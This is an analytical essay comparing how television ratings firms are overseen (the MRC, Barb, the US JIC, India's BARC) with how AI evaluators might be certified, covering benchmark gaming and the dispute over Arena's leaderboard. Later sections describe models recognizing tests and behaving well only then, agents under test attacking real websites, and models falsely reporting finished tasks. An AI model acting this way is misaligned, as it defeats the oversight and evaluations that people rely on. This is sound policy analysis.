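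The 2021 suspension is strong evidence against a former Nielsen employee's anonymous claim to AdExchanger that the MRC was "in Nielsen's back pocket." So is the outcome of a 2023 meeting about accrediting Nielsen ratings that included Amazon's own streaming data, which ended without a vote because the proposal was unlikely to pass. But the members' independence from Nielsen did not make them impartial, as the reported reasons for opposing the proposal were largely commercial. Networks were annoyed that Nielsen had not offered to include their data in the same way, and agencies did not want to pay more for what they considered inflated ratings.

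Companies can also leave the accreditation process voluntarily. Some networks and agencies set up a joint industry committee in 2023 with a faster certification program, and one of the firms it certified, VideoAmp, left the MRC's process in 2026. Daily Research News reported that at about the same time Nielsen withdrew the advertising part of Nielsen One, its system for measuring audiences across television and digital media, from the process. Leaving may do Nielsen little harm. When the MRC revoked accreditation for Nielsen's radio diaries in seven markets in October 2025, a Nielsen spokesperson told a sister publication of Radio Ink that "our measurement remains the currency."

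## What other ways of overseeing audience measurement have been tried?

The MRC judges a ratings service after a private firm has designed it and, often, begun selling it. British broadcasters and advertising agencies instead own their national ratings body and hire firms to do the measuring. A group of American networks set up a committee in 2023 that certifies several of Nielsen's rivals. The European Union has imposed legal duties on audience measurement providers. India requires them to register with the government, which in July 2026 ordered the country's only television ratings body to stop publishing.

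### Britain: the users commission the ratings

The Broadcasters' Audience Research Board (Barb) began in 1981 under the BBC, ITV and the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, which represents agencies. Channel 4, Channel 5 and Sky became owners in 1999, and advertisers have had a seat on the board since 2008, according to Barb (2017). The owners underwrite the service, which does not aim to make a profit, according to Barb's *Future Into View Overview* (2016). Their interests differ, since ITV sells advertising, agencies buy it, and the BBC carries none in Britain but still cares how its audience compares with ITV's.

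Barb decides what it wants measured and invites firms to bid for the work. Kantar won its current contracts, which run until the end of 2029, in a competitive tender. According to Barb, Kantar and another research firm, RSMB, proposed improvements during the bidding that allowed a much larger panel. Research Live's *Barb re-appoints Kantar for audience measurement* reported an increase from 5,150 to 7,000 homes, which in a random sample would cut standard errors by about 14%. Barb splits the work among several firms. Barb (2026) announced that for 2027–2029, NatCen and RSMB will run the household survey that helps keep the panel representative, and Ipsos will recruit new panel homes.

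Barb, rather than its contractors, controls access to the data, so it can change contractors and keep the currency. Under Barb's *Rate Card* (2022), companies that do not underwrite the service must accept Barb's terms before they can use it. Even the communications regulator is a customer. Ofcom (2026) agreed to pay about £1 million for eleven months of data and sought no other bids because only one supplier held the rights.

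Barb replaced its main contractor in 2002, with poor results. It had decided two years earlier to replace Taylor Nelson Sofres, which had held the main contract for more than 30 years. The new contractor, Advanced Television Research (ATR), had no office in Britain and proposed a different meter, according to Douglas in *No clear picture yet from TV's new ratings system*. Barb also wanted an entirely new panel. Research Live (2001) reported that ATR had committed to at least 4,500 reporting homes by January 1, but the year began with 3,800, against a full target of 5,100, according to BBC News (2002).

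Barb withheld the first ratings until January 15 while it ran more checks, The Media Leader's *BARB Data Suspended Until 15 January* (2002) reported. The figures alarmed ITV. January viewing of its main channel was down 23% from a year earlier, compared with a 10% fall for BBC1, according to The Media Leader's *TV Viewing Round-Up* (2002).

Sampling error from the shortage of homes cannot explain ITV's apparent loss of viewers. A random sample of 3,800 has a standard error only 16% larger than a sample of 5,100, and ITV's audience was big enough to measure well with either. The cause must have been mainly the mix of homes, the new equipment, a real change in viewing or some combination of these. Barb called the comparison with 2001 misleading. It had redesigned the panel to match the population more closely, so the old panel may have overstated ITV's audience.

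Repairs were slow. In February, Marketing Week's *Crisis deepens as BARB panel delayed again* (2002) reported that the full panel had been postponed for a third time. The Independent reported that the panel was still about 900 short after that summer's soccer World Cup. Meanwhile, the market had to trade on the incomplete panel.

Barb's owners could at least hold its leaders responsible, which Nielsen's customers have never been able to do. The Independent reported that the industry was about to oust the chairman, who came from advertising. His likely successor had run the television business of Carlton, an ITV company. The choice was awkward because ITV had lost the most under the new ratings.

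### The American committee for Nielsen's rivals

OpenAP, a consortium of television companies, launched the US joint industry committee (JIC) in January 2023 with Fox, NBCUniversal, Paramount, TelevisaUnivision, Warner Bros. Discovery and the VAB, the trade association that had challenged Nielsen's pandemic ratings. The JIC reviews services that private firms have already built, whereas Barb commissions ratings. The MRC also reviews existing services, but Daily Research News Online's *'JIC' Certification for Comscore and VideoAmp* (2024) reported that the JIC's founders wanted faster approvals.

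The JIC published a scoring rubric in June 2023 and used it to grade firms' written answers. That September it conditionally certified Comscore, iSpot and VideoAmp (U.S. Joint Industry Committee, 2023), and then examined their data. In April 2024 the committee voted by majority to give Comscore and VideoAmp full certification, as a subcommittee had proposed, according to TV Technology's *JIC Certifies Comscore and VideoAmp Ahead of 2025 Upfronts*. These first full certifications came 15 months after the committee's launch. iSpot received full certification later.

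AdExchanger's *The JIC Certifies Comscore And VideoAmp As National TV Currencies* reports that certification means a firm's data is accurate and representative enough of the population for companies to trade on. The JIC also assesses a service separately for three types of deal: those based on households, on viewers' age and sex, and on more specialized audiences, such as likely car buyers. AdExchanger's *Comscore, iSpot and VideoAmp Get Another Stamp Of Approval From JIC* reports that Comscore was not approved for deals based on age and sex until a later review.

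Nielsen refused to take part unless the JIC addressed its concerns, including those about the committee's methodology, handling of Nielsen's intellectual property and relationship to the MRC, according to Daily Research News Online's *Comscore, iSpot, VideoAmp Get Conditional Certification* (2023). Nielsen had an interest in slowing a program meant to help its rivals. Because Nielsen stayed out, the JIC never put the dominant service through the same test as its challengers.

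One problem is that customers can easily confuse the JIC's approval with the MRC's. The MRC relies on outside accountants, while the JIC's own working group designed and carried out its follow-up audit, according to Research Live's *JIC mid-term audit certifies Comscore, ISpot and VideoAmp*. MediaPost's *JIC Issues Updated Measurement Provider Analysis* reported that, in its review for the 2025–26 season, the JIC found VideoAmp's answers less detailed in places, which "reduced the audit team's ability to fully evaluate" parts of its method. The JIC still concluded that all three firms met or exceeded its benchmarks, whereas an accountant who could not fully examine a method would have trouble giving it a clean opinion.

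That review is the JIC's latest major assessment. A firm can now seek approval from the JIC or the MRC, whichever suits it. Comscore has approval from both, while VideoAmp has left the MRC's process. Certification has shifted little spending, though, and Nielsen still receives most of what is spent on national currency.

### Europe and platforms that measure themselves

Online platforms such as YouTube and Facebook sell advertising and also report how many people saw it, so they are not third parties under the ISO/IEC vocabulary. CMPF, a research center on media freedom at the European University Institute, says their measurements use huge amounts of data but lack independent verification or transparent methods. Smaller news publishers, which cannot easily prove the size of their own audiences, compete with these platforms for advertising.

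Article 24 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) requires every audience measurement system to follow seven principles: transparency, impartiality, inclusiveness, proportionality, non-discrimination, comparability and verifiability. Providers of "proprietary" systems, including the platforms, must also explain their methods to media companies and advertisers, undergo an independent audit every year and supply measurement data on request, according to *Audience measurement*, a page by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. National regulators are also supposed to encourage industry codes of conduct.

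The law leaves the seven principles undefined, as broadcasters pointed out in ACT, EBU and egta's *Joint Media Industry Position EMFA Audience Measurement Guidelines* (2025). This makes the audits hard to interpret. An auditor can check whether a platform published its method, but "comparability" could mean that the platform must count a view after the same number of seconds as a broadcaster, or only that it must disclose the difference. The broadcasters asked the European Commission for guidelines to settle such questions.

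The EBU (2025), which represents public broadcasters, also wanted a broad definition of a proprietary measurer that would cover telecom operators, streaming services and the makers of connected devices. The Audience Measurement Coalition (2025), which represents measurement firms, argued that self-regulated systems already provide representative samples, shared governance and independent audits, and wanted the codes to build on those systems. Both groups were asking for rules that would burden platforms more than themselves. They have a point, since a platform that measures its own audience chooses its method without any outside buyer or rival taking part.

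### What happened in India's tampering case?

India's ratings had problems well before 2020. TRAI (2024), the country's telecom and broadcasting regulator, recounts complaints about an earlier system's secretive selection of panel homes, poor protection of those homes' identities, lack of audits, and shared ownership between ratings firms and the companies that used their ratings. The industry responded by creating the Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC), which began operating in 2015. Broadcasters own 60% of it, and advertisers and agencies own 20% each, according to exchange4media's *BARC blackout* (2026).

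In October 2020 BARC, through its contractor Hansa Research, complained to the Mumbai police that television channels were rigging their ratings. The police alleged that the news channel Republic TV and several others had bribed panel homes to watch them. They arrested more than 12 people, including Republic's head of distribution, and later accused its editor-in-chief and BARC's former chief executive of tampering with ratings together, ThePrint reported.

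No trial ever tested these allegations. In September 2022 the Enforcement Directorate, a federal agency that investigates financial crime, said it had found no evidence against Republic's channels. It called the police's forensic report "superficial," according to Newslaundry's *2020 TRP scam case Maharashtra court allows cops to withdraw prosecution* (2024). Newslaundry's *No evidence ED gives clean chit to Republic TV and R Bharat* (2022) reported that the agency did have leads on homes paid to watch two other channels, and that it alleged a wider conspiracy to influence panel homes. In March 2024 a Mumbai court let the prosecution drop the police case. The prosecutor had argued that a conviction was unlikely and, according to the Free Press Journal's *TRP manipulation case withdrawn metropolitan magistrate accepts prosecutions plea*, that no victim had come forward.

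So the case did not establish that any channel had cheated. Tampering probably did happen, though, given the Directorate's leads and BARC's complaints to police in several states. Newslaundry's *There was a ‘TRP scam’ before Republic TV. What happened to it?* (2020) reports that Hansa had made a similar complaint in the city of Gwalior in 2018 and that nothing came of it. The absence of victims is weak evidence against tampering, because an advertiser who overpays for a channel cannot know which panel homes took money.

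Small channels are the easiest to inflate. If 80 panel homes are watching a channel, bribing another eight to watch raises its rating by 10%. The same eight would add only 0.1% to the rating of a channel with 8,000.

BARC temporarily stopped publishing ratings for news channels. When the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting told it to resume, the ratings had to be four-week rolling averages, according to *Barc to resume news genre ratings with immediate effect*. Averaging smooths out chance variation, but it doesn't correct for a household that takes bribes every week. The ministry also set up a group to consider using data from set-top boxes, which would make bribery harder because the ratings would include far more homes.

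### India's rules of 2026

The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *TV Ratings Policy 2026* (2026), issued on March 27, replaced rules from 2014. It requires ratings agencies to meter at least 80,000 homes and replace a quarter of them each year. Agencies must publish their methods, the anonymized data behind their ratings and an annual independent audit. A ministry team must also audit the agencies at least once a year.

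Several of these rules would make tampering harder, but one does little to prevent it. It requires an agency to recruit 10% more homes than it needs and choose at random which ones to use. With 88,000 homes recruited for 80,000 places, a bribed home still has a 91% chance of being chosen.

The policy bars people in broadcasting or advertising from a ratings agency's board and limits shared ownership, but BARC is exempt from both rules because it is an industry body. It still needs independent directors, and the policy at first required them to fill half the board. Six weeks later, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Amendment to Television Ratings Policy 2026* (2026) cut this to a third, dropped a plan for panels to grow to 120,000 homes and gave BARC until late December to reach 80,000.

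The government also took strong control of the publication of ratings. It can inspect agencies without notice, suspend an agency's ratings for a month after a first violation, and cancel the agency's registration after a fourth violation within a year. A suspension harms broadcasters and advertisers as well as the agency that broke the rules.

The ministry had already used its older powers for a purpose unrelated to accuracy. On March 6 it ordered BARC to withhold news ratings because of "unwarranted sensationalism and speculative content" in coverage of the Israel–Iran conflict, according to ThePrint's *Govt rewrites TV ratings rules, gives itself sweeping powers to audit* (2026). exchange4media's *MIB directs BARC to stop charging news broadcasters during TRP blackout period* (2026) reports that in June the ministry told BARC not to charge news broadcasters during the halt.

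In July the ministry ordered BARC to stop publishing all television ratings until it was registered under the new policy, according to Business Standard's *Broadcasters want Barc ratings back* (2026). The policy was designed to make ratings more trustworthy. At the end of the month, exchange4media (2026) reported that BARC had conditional approval to resume. But there were still no weekly ratings on November 22, according to Madhyamam's *ബാർക്ക് ടി.ആർ.പി പ്രതിസന്ധി* (2026), so the market had gone more than four months without them.

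### How do the designs compare?

| | Independence from broadcasters and platforms | Main cost | Room for competition | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barb | Broadcasters own most of the body, but outside firms do the measuring | One shared service, paid for by owners and other users | Firms compete for contracts, not for customers | Contracts last for years, and changing contractors can be disruptive |
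| US JIC | Private firms measure; networks lead the body that certifies them | Each firm builds its own service | Several certified firms | 15 months to the first full certifications |
| Media Freedom Act | Platforms may measure themselves | Disclosure and annual audits | Allows many systems | Does not prescribe one method |
| India's 2026 policy | Broadcasters own 60% of BARC; the government decides whether it may publish | A very large panel and several layers of audit | No limit on the number of agencies | Registration has held up existing ratings for months |

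Joint ownership protects best against errors that help every broadcaster at the buyers' expense, provided that buyers have enough votes. It offers less protection to a small channel that owns no share of the ratings body. India's experience also shows that independence from broadcasters isn't enough, because a government has no advertising to sell but still cares how news channels cover a war.

Competition between ratings agencies is expensive. India cut the minimum net worth for an agency from 200 million rupees to 50 million, but a new agency must still meter 80,000 homes and survey at least 800,000. That panel would be more than eleven times the size of Barb's, although India is a much larger and more varied country. Two firms, TAM India and Chrome DM, have applied anyway, according to Business Standard's *India may get multiple TV ratings agencies* (2026). Experts told the newspaper that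 two agencies could both follow the policy and still report different audiences for the same program. Barb avoids that problem by having firms compete before measurement starts, but if the winner performs badly, users have no other ratings to trade on.

The JIC has been the quickest to approve new methods, partly because it accepted less evidence. Even sensible government rules can slow new methods down. India's policy excludes viewing of "landing pages," the channels that appear automatically when someone switches on a set-top box. BARC agreed that this was forced viewing, but cable companies challenged the rule, and a court suspended it until July 24. An unnamed executive told exchange4media that once such a definition is part of government policy, "methodology becomes a regulatory issue rather than simply a research decision."

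## How closely do AI evaluators resemble ratings firms?

Ratings firms disagree about methods, but they all sell similar estimates of audiences. AI evaluators produce several kinds of result, and some evaluators can't start work until the company they are assessing gives them access.

### The evaluators and their users

Specialist testers such as METR and Apollo Research, both of which began as nonprofits, look for dangerous abilities and behavior in the most advanced models. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo for testing whether models deceive people. Consultancies review their clients' systems and controls. Benchmark makers, many of them university researchers, write standard sets of tasks. Public leaderboards rank many models. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began as a research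 project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Several governments also run testing institutes.

| Type | Typical result | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist testers | A judgment about dangerous abilities or a company's safety argument | Often early access to unreleased models |
| Consultancies | A report on a client's systems and controls | A contract, documents and interviews with staff |
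| Benchmark makers | A score on a fixed set of tasks | Usually only the access that any customer can buy |
| Public leaderboards | A ranking of many models | Public access, plus cooperation to test unreleased models |
| Government institutes | Test results, some of them confidential | Often early access, usually by agreement |

Evaluators of the same type can have very different powers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. An institute can therefore be credited as an author of an evaluation that it is unable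 to repeat.

Many groups use the results. Dave and colleagues describe developers adjusting their training in response to scores, customers choosing models by them, investors funding high scorers, and journalists reporting them. Some developers have tied release decisions to tests of dangerous abilities, and the European Union requires companies to evaluate the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are turning to evaluators too, and that California has two new laws on the subject.

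Users of AI evaluations can read the same score in opposite ways. If a model scores high at finding software flaws, a security firm may want to buy it, while a regulator may worry about it. Television ratings are different because their users agree that a bigger audience is worth more.

### An earlier attempt to borrow the model

In *What social media platforms can learn from audience measurement*, Napoli and Napoli (2019) explored the oversight of audience ratings as a possible template for the self-regulation of social media. They drew parallels between ratings systems and platforms, treating both as "black boxes" whose workings outsiders can't see.

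Platforms and ratings firms are most alike in their secrecy. A platform has a commercial reason to hide the formula that ranks its posts, just as a ratings firm has a reason to hide parts of its method, and an auditor could examine either in confidence. They are less alike in what they do, since a ratings firm describes an audience while a platform decides what its users see. Auditors can compare a ratings sample with the population, but there is no similar agreement about what a news feed ought to contain. The MRC also depends on members who use ratings professionally and can question the firm's experts, whereas a platform's ordinary users have no such organization.

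AI evaluation fits the original ratings arrangement better than the social media proposal does in one respect. In that proposal, the platform takes the place of the ratings firm, so the overseer audits the company whose conduct worries people. An AI evaluator, like Nielsen, measures somebody else, and an accrediting body would check the evaluator.

Governments began regulating social media platforms without waiting for them to regulate themselves. *Outside the Black Box* describes this "regulatory turn" and gives the EU's Digital Services Act as an example. The EU has since regulated audience measurement systems too, and in *EU Audience Measurement Regulation*, van Drunen, Dodds and colleagues (2026) call the new rules the first EU legislation to do so.

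### Who needs whose permission?

Nielsen needed the cooperation of households to count CBS's viewers, but it did not need the network's permission. There are partial exceptions. Arbitron's Portable People Meter could detect only stations that encoded their broadcasts, and newer ratings services depend on data from cable and television companies. But broadcasters generally needed Nielsen more than it needed any one of them, since it could drop ABC as a client and stay in business.

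Many AI evaluators, by contrast, depend on the developers whose models they test. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but testing an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off, usually requires the developer's help. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

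Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember who worked on both of the state's new laws, told CalMatters, in a story republished by Lost Coast Outpost, that she hears evaluators worry about this. They feel they must be careful, she said, because "we want them to let us back in." Her account is secondhand and does not identify any finding that an evaluator suppressed. The incentive is still real, and an evaluator can respond to it by softening a sentence or leaving out a doubtful result, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

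Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator must be free to publish and also able to run and repeat its tests over time. A group that relies on free computing credits from a developer may be unable to test the next model after publishing a harsh report. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, data or funding never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and comes from places where computing is scarce, but even well-funded evaluators in London or San Francisco depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

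The Broadcast Rating Council's main task was to restrain ratings firms that their customers could not easily replace. An AI accreditor would also have to protect evaluators from the companies they measure. Its approval might also matter more than the MRC's. Nielsen kept its customers after losing accreditation, but a developer could immediately shut out an evaluator that lost accreditation. Developers that gained influence over the accreditor could therefore use accreditation to exclude their toughest critics.

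### Who plays the buyer's part?

Sellers of advertising gain from high ratings and buyers gain from low ones. Neither side necessarily wants an accurate rating, but a large error in either direction costs one of them money and gives that side a reason to investigate. The networks' losses in 2020 led them to challenge Nielsen's pandemic figures.

In AI, the developer is the seller, and the closest equivalent to a buyer is a company that pays to use a model. These customers want to know whether a developer has inflated a score for coding or document analysis. But they pay mainly for how much they use a model, and the developer doesn't owe them compensation if the model falls short of its benchmark results. Dave and colleagues also treat AI capability as a "credence good," which buyers can't assess directly. Customers may notice that a model writes poor code but have no way of noticing that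 it would help a stranger build a weapon.

Customers may even side with the developer against stricter safety tests, because these can delay a model they want or lead to safeguards that refuse some legitimate requests. If the model later contributes to a disaster, most of the victims may be people who never bought anything from the developer. Those people have the strongest interest in an honest safety test, but they take no part in the transaction.

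Governments can act for them, but a government may also want its country's AI companies to grow quickly. It also has less information than advertisers had, because advertisers could compare ratings with their own sales, while regulators rely largely on public scores, audits and incident reports.

The lack of a buyer affects the quality of the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a private benchmark maker that receives only a fraction of the value its work creates. The maker stops investing once another dollar spent would bring it less than a dollar back, even if further spending would still be worthwhile for society. Suppose better tasks would cost $3 million to write and be worth $10 million in total to the people who rely on the benchmark. A maker that could collect only a fifth of that benefit would lose $1 million by writing the tasks, so it would not write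 them. The ratings laboratory SMART closed for a similar reason.

### Can anyone check the answer?

When people doubted Nielsen's meters around 1970, researchers could telephone homes and ask what they were watching. The two methods had different weaknesses but measured the same thing, so when they disagreed, clients knew where to look for errors. Such checks had become rare by 2005 only because the networks had stopped paying for them.

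Some AI results allow a similar check. A second evaluator can repeat a test, write new tasks that require the same skill, or compare the score with how well the model does at a customer's real work. The risk of a rare catastrophe is much harder to check. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million independent trials without a failure. The evaluator would also have to guess the conditions in which a disaster might occur and make the trials resemble them, so two evaluators may agree because they made the same guess.

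Evaluators therefore study the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. They ask whether a model has the necessary abilities, whether it ever tries to misuse them and whether the developer's safeguards would stop it. Smaller incidents provide a further check. Lost Coast Outpost reports that in 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked the websites of real businesses and governments. Such incidents can prove an assurance wrong, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe from their number requires a chain of assumptions.

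An overseer of AI evaluators would thus have to judge arguments as well as records, which accountants are less trained to do. It would also have to consider whether the tests are safe because, unlike a badly run television panel, which produces bad ratings, a badly run test of an AI agent can damage a company that had nothing to do with the test.

### Gaming the measurement

When Nielsen collected diaries only in the four "sweeps" months, local stations saved their strongest programs, biggest contests and most sensational news reports for those months to raise their ratings. The extra viewers were real, but the sweeps were not typical of the year. If a station's audience was 20% larger in those four months than in the other eight, its sweeps rating overstated its average for the year by 12.5%. Meters that recorded viewing all year removed most of this advantage.

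Tuning a model to a benchmark is similar. The developer trains the model on the kinds of questions in the test, and it does get better at them, but the improvement may not extend to other work. Contamination is worse, because the training data include the test questions themselves and the model may remember the answers. That is closer to the rigging alleged in India, where the ratings would have recorded viewing that bribed households did not choose.

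Benchmarks become less informative over time, even without gaming. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current AI models, and it becomes less informative as more developers train on it or on close variants. AI models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, within 18 months of its release. Suppose two models both answer the same 90 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly, and one answers five of the remaining ten while the other answers seven. They score 95 and 97, but only ten questions distinguish them, and a difference of two could easily be chance. A television panel needs new homes from time to time, but it does not become uninformative because programs improve.

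An AI model may also recognize a test and behave differently, whereas a television program can't detect whether a panel home is watching it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks, recognizes nine tests out of ten, and always behaves well in the tests it recognizes. An evaluator will measure a rate of about 0.2%, and a larger test will only make that wrong figure more precise. The nearest parallel in the ratings record, though not a close one, is the 1963 discovery that a station could have predicted whom Hooper's interviewers would survey.

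When Arena raised $200 million in October 2026, it said that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has a commercial reason to say this, because it sells an alternative in which people using the models supply the test questions. Still, developers can't memorize those questions beforehand, and a steady supply of new ones makes it harder to prepare for a particular test, as year-round metering does. But anyone can vote, which creates an opening for fraud. LMArena (2025) described limits on votes from a single internet address and checks for automated voting, which serve much the same purpose as keeping the identities of panel homes secret.

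### Is a public leaderboard a currency?

Arena comes closer than any other evaluator to producing a common number. A user enters a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. People had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena was then earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by selling detailed analysis to companies, including the developers it ranks.

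The Tow Center's *Approaches to traditional media measurement* describes the most basic role of audience measurement as achieving consensus on a number. A popular AI benchmark does something similar. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup in *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) that many benchmarks are of low quality, but that people keep using them to compare new models with old ones. Similarly, advertisers stay with Nielsen partly because its long historical series let them compare new ratings with old ones.

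But developers do not set prices by the Arena score, so it is not fully a currency. A customer can ignore the leaderboard and test a few models on its own work, whereas an advertiser has to agree on an audience figure with the seller.

The two also differ in how they sample people. Nielsen tries to recruit a panel that matches the population, and the MRC checks how well it succeeds, whereas Arena's voters decide for themselves whether to take part. LMArena said it believed the platform's openness would attract users who reflect AI users in general, but that belief would not satisfy the MRC. If programmers or enthusiasts vote more than other people, collecting more votes will not correct the bias in the ranking.

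### What the leaderboard study found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing Arena has had to an outside audit. It combines records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that Arena ranks, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its competitors' models. They disclosed this interest. Their stake in the result, like News Corp.'s in its campaign against the people meter, is a reason to check the evidence rather than dismiss it.

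Their main complaint was that Arena let developers privately test unreleased models under false names, see the scores and withdraw the ones they did not like. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted ten private variants from Google, none from academic laboratories and 27 from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards.

This matters because every score contains some chance error. Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

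P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)),

where s_A and s_B are their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time. If a developer enters several variants and publishes only the highest score, it will tend to pick one that was lucky as well as good.

The researchers showed this by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

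LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' margins of error, about 20 points for each score, overlapped. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer allowed to choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

### How large was the advantage?

The two sides disagreed widely about how much private testing raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues reported inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this would shrink toward zero as new votes arrived.

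A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on the part due to luck. With 3,000 votes and evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 13. A model with a 13-point lead over another would beat it 52% of the time, instead of 50% if they were even. That advantage is small, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close together.

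Larger gains require real differences between the variants. LMArena considers these gains legitimate because private testing helps developers find their best model, but the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best for other purposes, or even the one that customers get. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public version, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. New votes on the tested version could not have corrected this mismatch. The MRC avoids the problem by accrediting a particular service and reviewing it again after a material change.

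### Who received the data?

Developers also learn from the requests that Arena's users type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of comparisons, compared with a peak of 3.3% for Reka, a small developer.

LMArena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, saying they made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The researchers counted fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from models with downloadable weights. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but showing those models more often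 gives the leading developers more data to help them stay ahead.

To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% of the training examples increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena replied that this does not show the same gain on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI rather than human voters. ArenaHard's results usually track Arena's closely, but a model trained for one could still do worse on the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the data helps with Arena's kind of question, though it doesn't reliably show how many places a model would gain.

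The researchers also found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking because a Bradley–Terry score depends on a network of comparisons. If an old model stops appearing while users' requests change, its score reflects comparisons that did not include newer models.

### What Arena changed

LMArena denied giving large developers special treatment. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use private testing if there was capacity. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

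LMArena still changed several rules. Under the policy it published in May 2025, all developers may test multiple variants, and LMArena keeps a public list of retired models and releases all the votes behind the public ranking so that others can reproduce the ranking. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. The ten-variant threshold is lenient, since the best of ten identical models would still score about 10 points too high after 3,000 votes each.

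The policy left out the researchers' most important recommendation, to publish every private score permanently. A developer could still test several unreleased models, receive the results in confidence and withdraw the weaker ones. The MRC's rules for pre-audits are stricter, because its staff may show members the report on a first-time applicant that drops out. No outside body can impose a similar rule on Arena.

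The stakes have grown since then. In October 2026, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, and Arena introduced a ranking of how well models' behavior matches what people want. According to IT之家, the ranking covers whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely reports that it has finished a task. Users encounter these failures often enough for Arena to count them, but catastrophes would be too rare to count this way. A developer that leads the ranking will be tempted to present its position as evidence that its models are safe in general.

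## What does the record suggest for certifying AI evaluators?

Arena sets its own rules, but lawmakers have begun to write rules for other AI evaluators. In 2026, California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on the subject, and members of Congress proposed a federal license.

### The rules so far

California's governor signed two laws on September 9, 2026, as Fox-Sowell reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One of them, SB 813, lets an evaluator apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designation. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law doesn't require evaluators to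 apply or developers to hire an IVO.

The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 to register with the same agency. Such an audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the rule probably doesn't apply to a researcher who tests a public model for a paper. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must describe its services in no more than 500 words, list its certifications and the standards it uses, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are valid. The agency publishes these details, but the law does not require it to check whether the auditor is competent.

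SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces its versions. At first, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify models. If a certified model later hurt someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission and had the state write safety standards, but lawmakers removed both on August 24, according to BSA, a software industry group. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.

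Under a Connecticut pilot program, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organizations to assess AI systems against state standards, and a policy institute will evaluate the pilot, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

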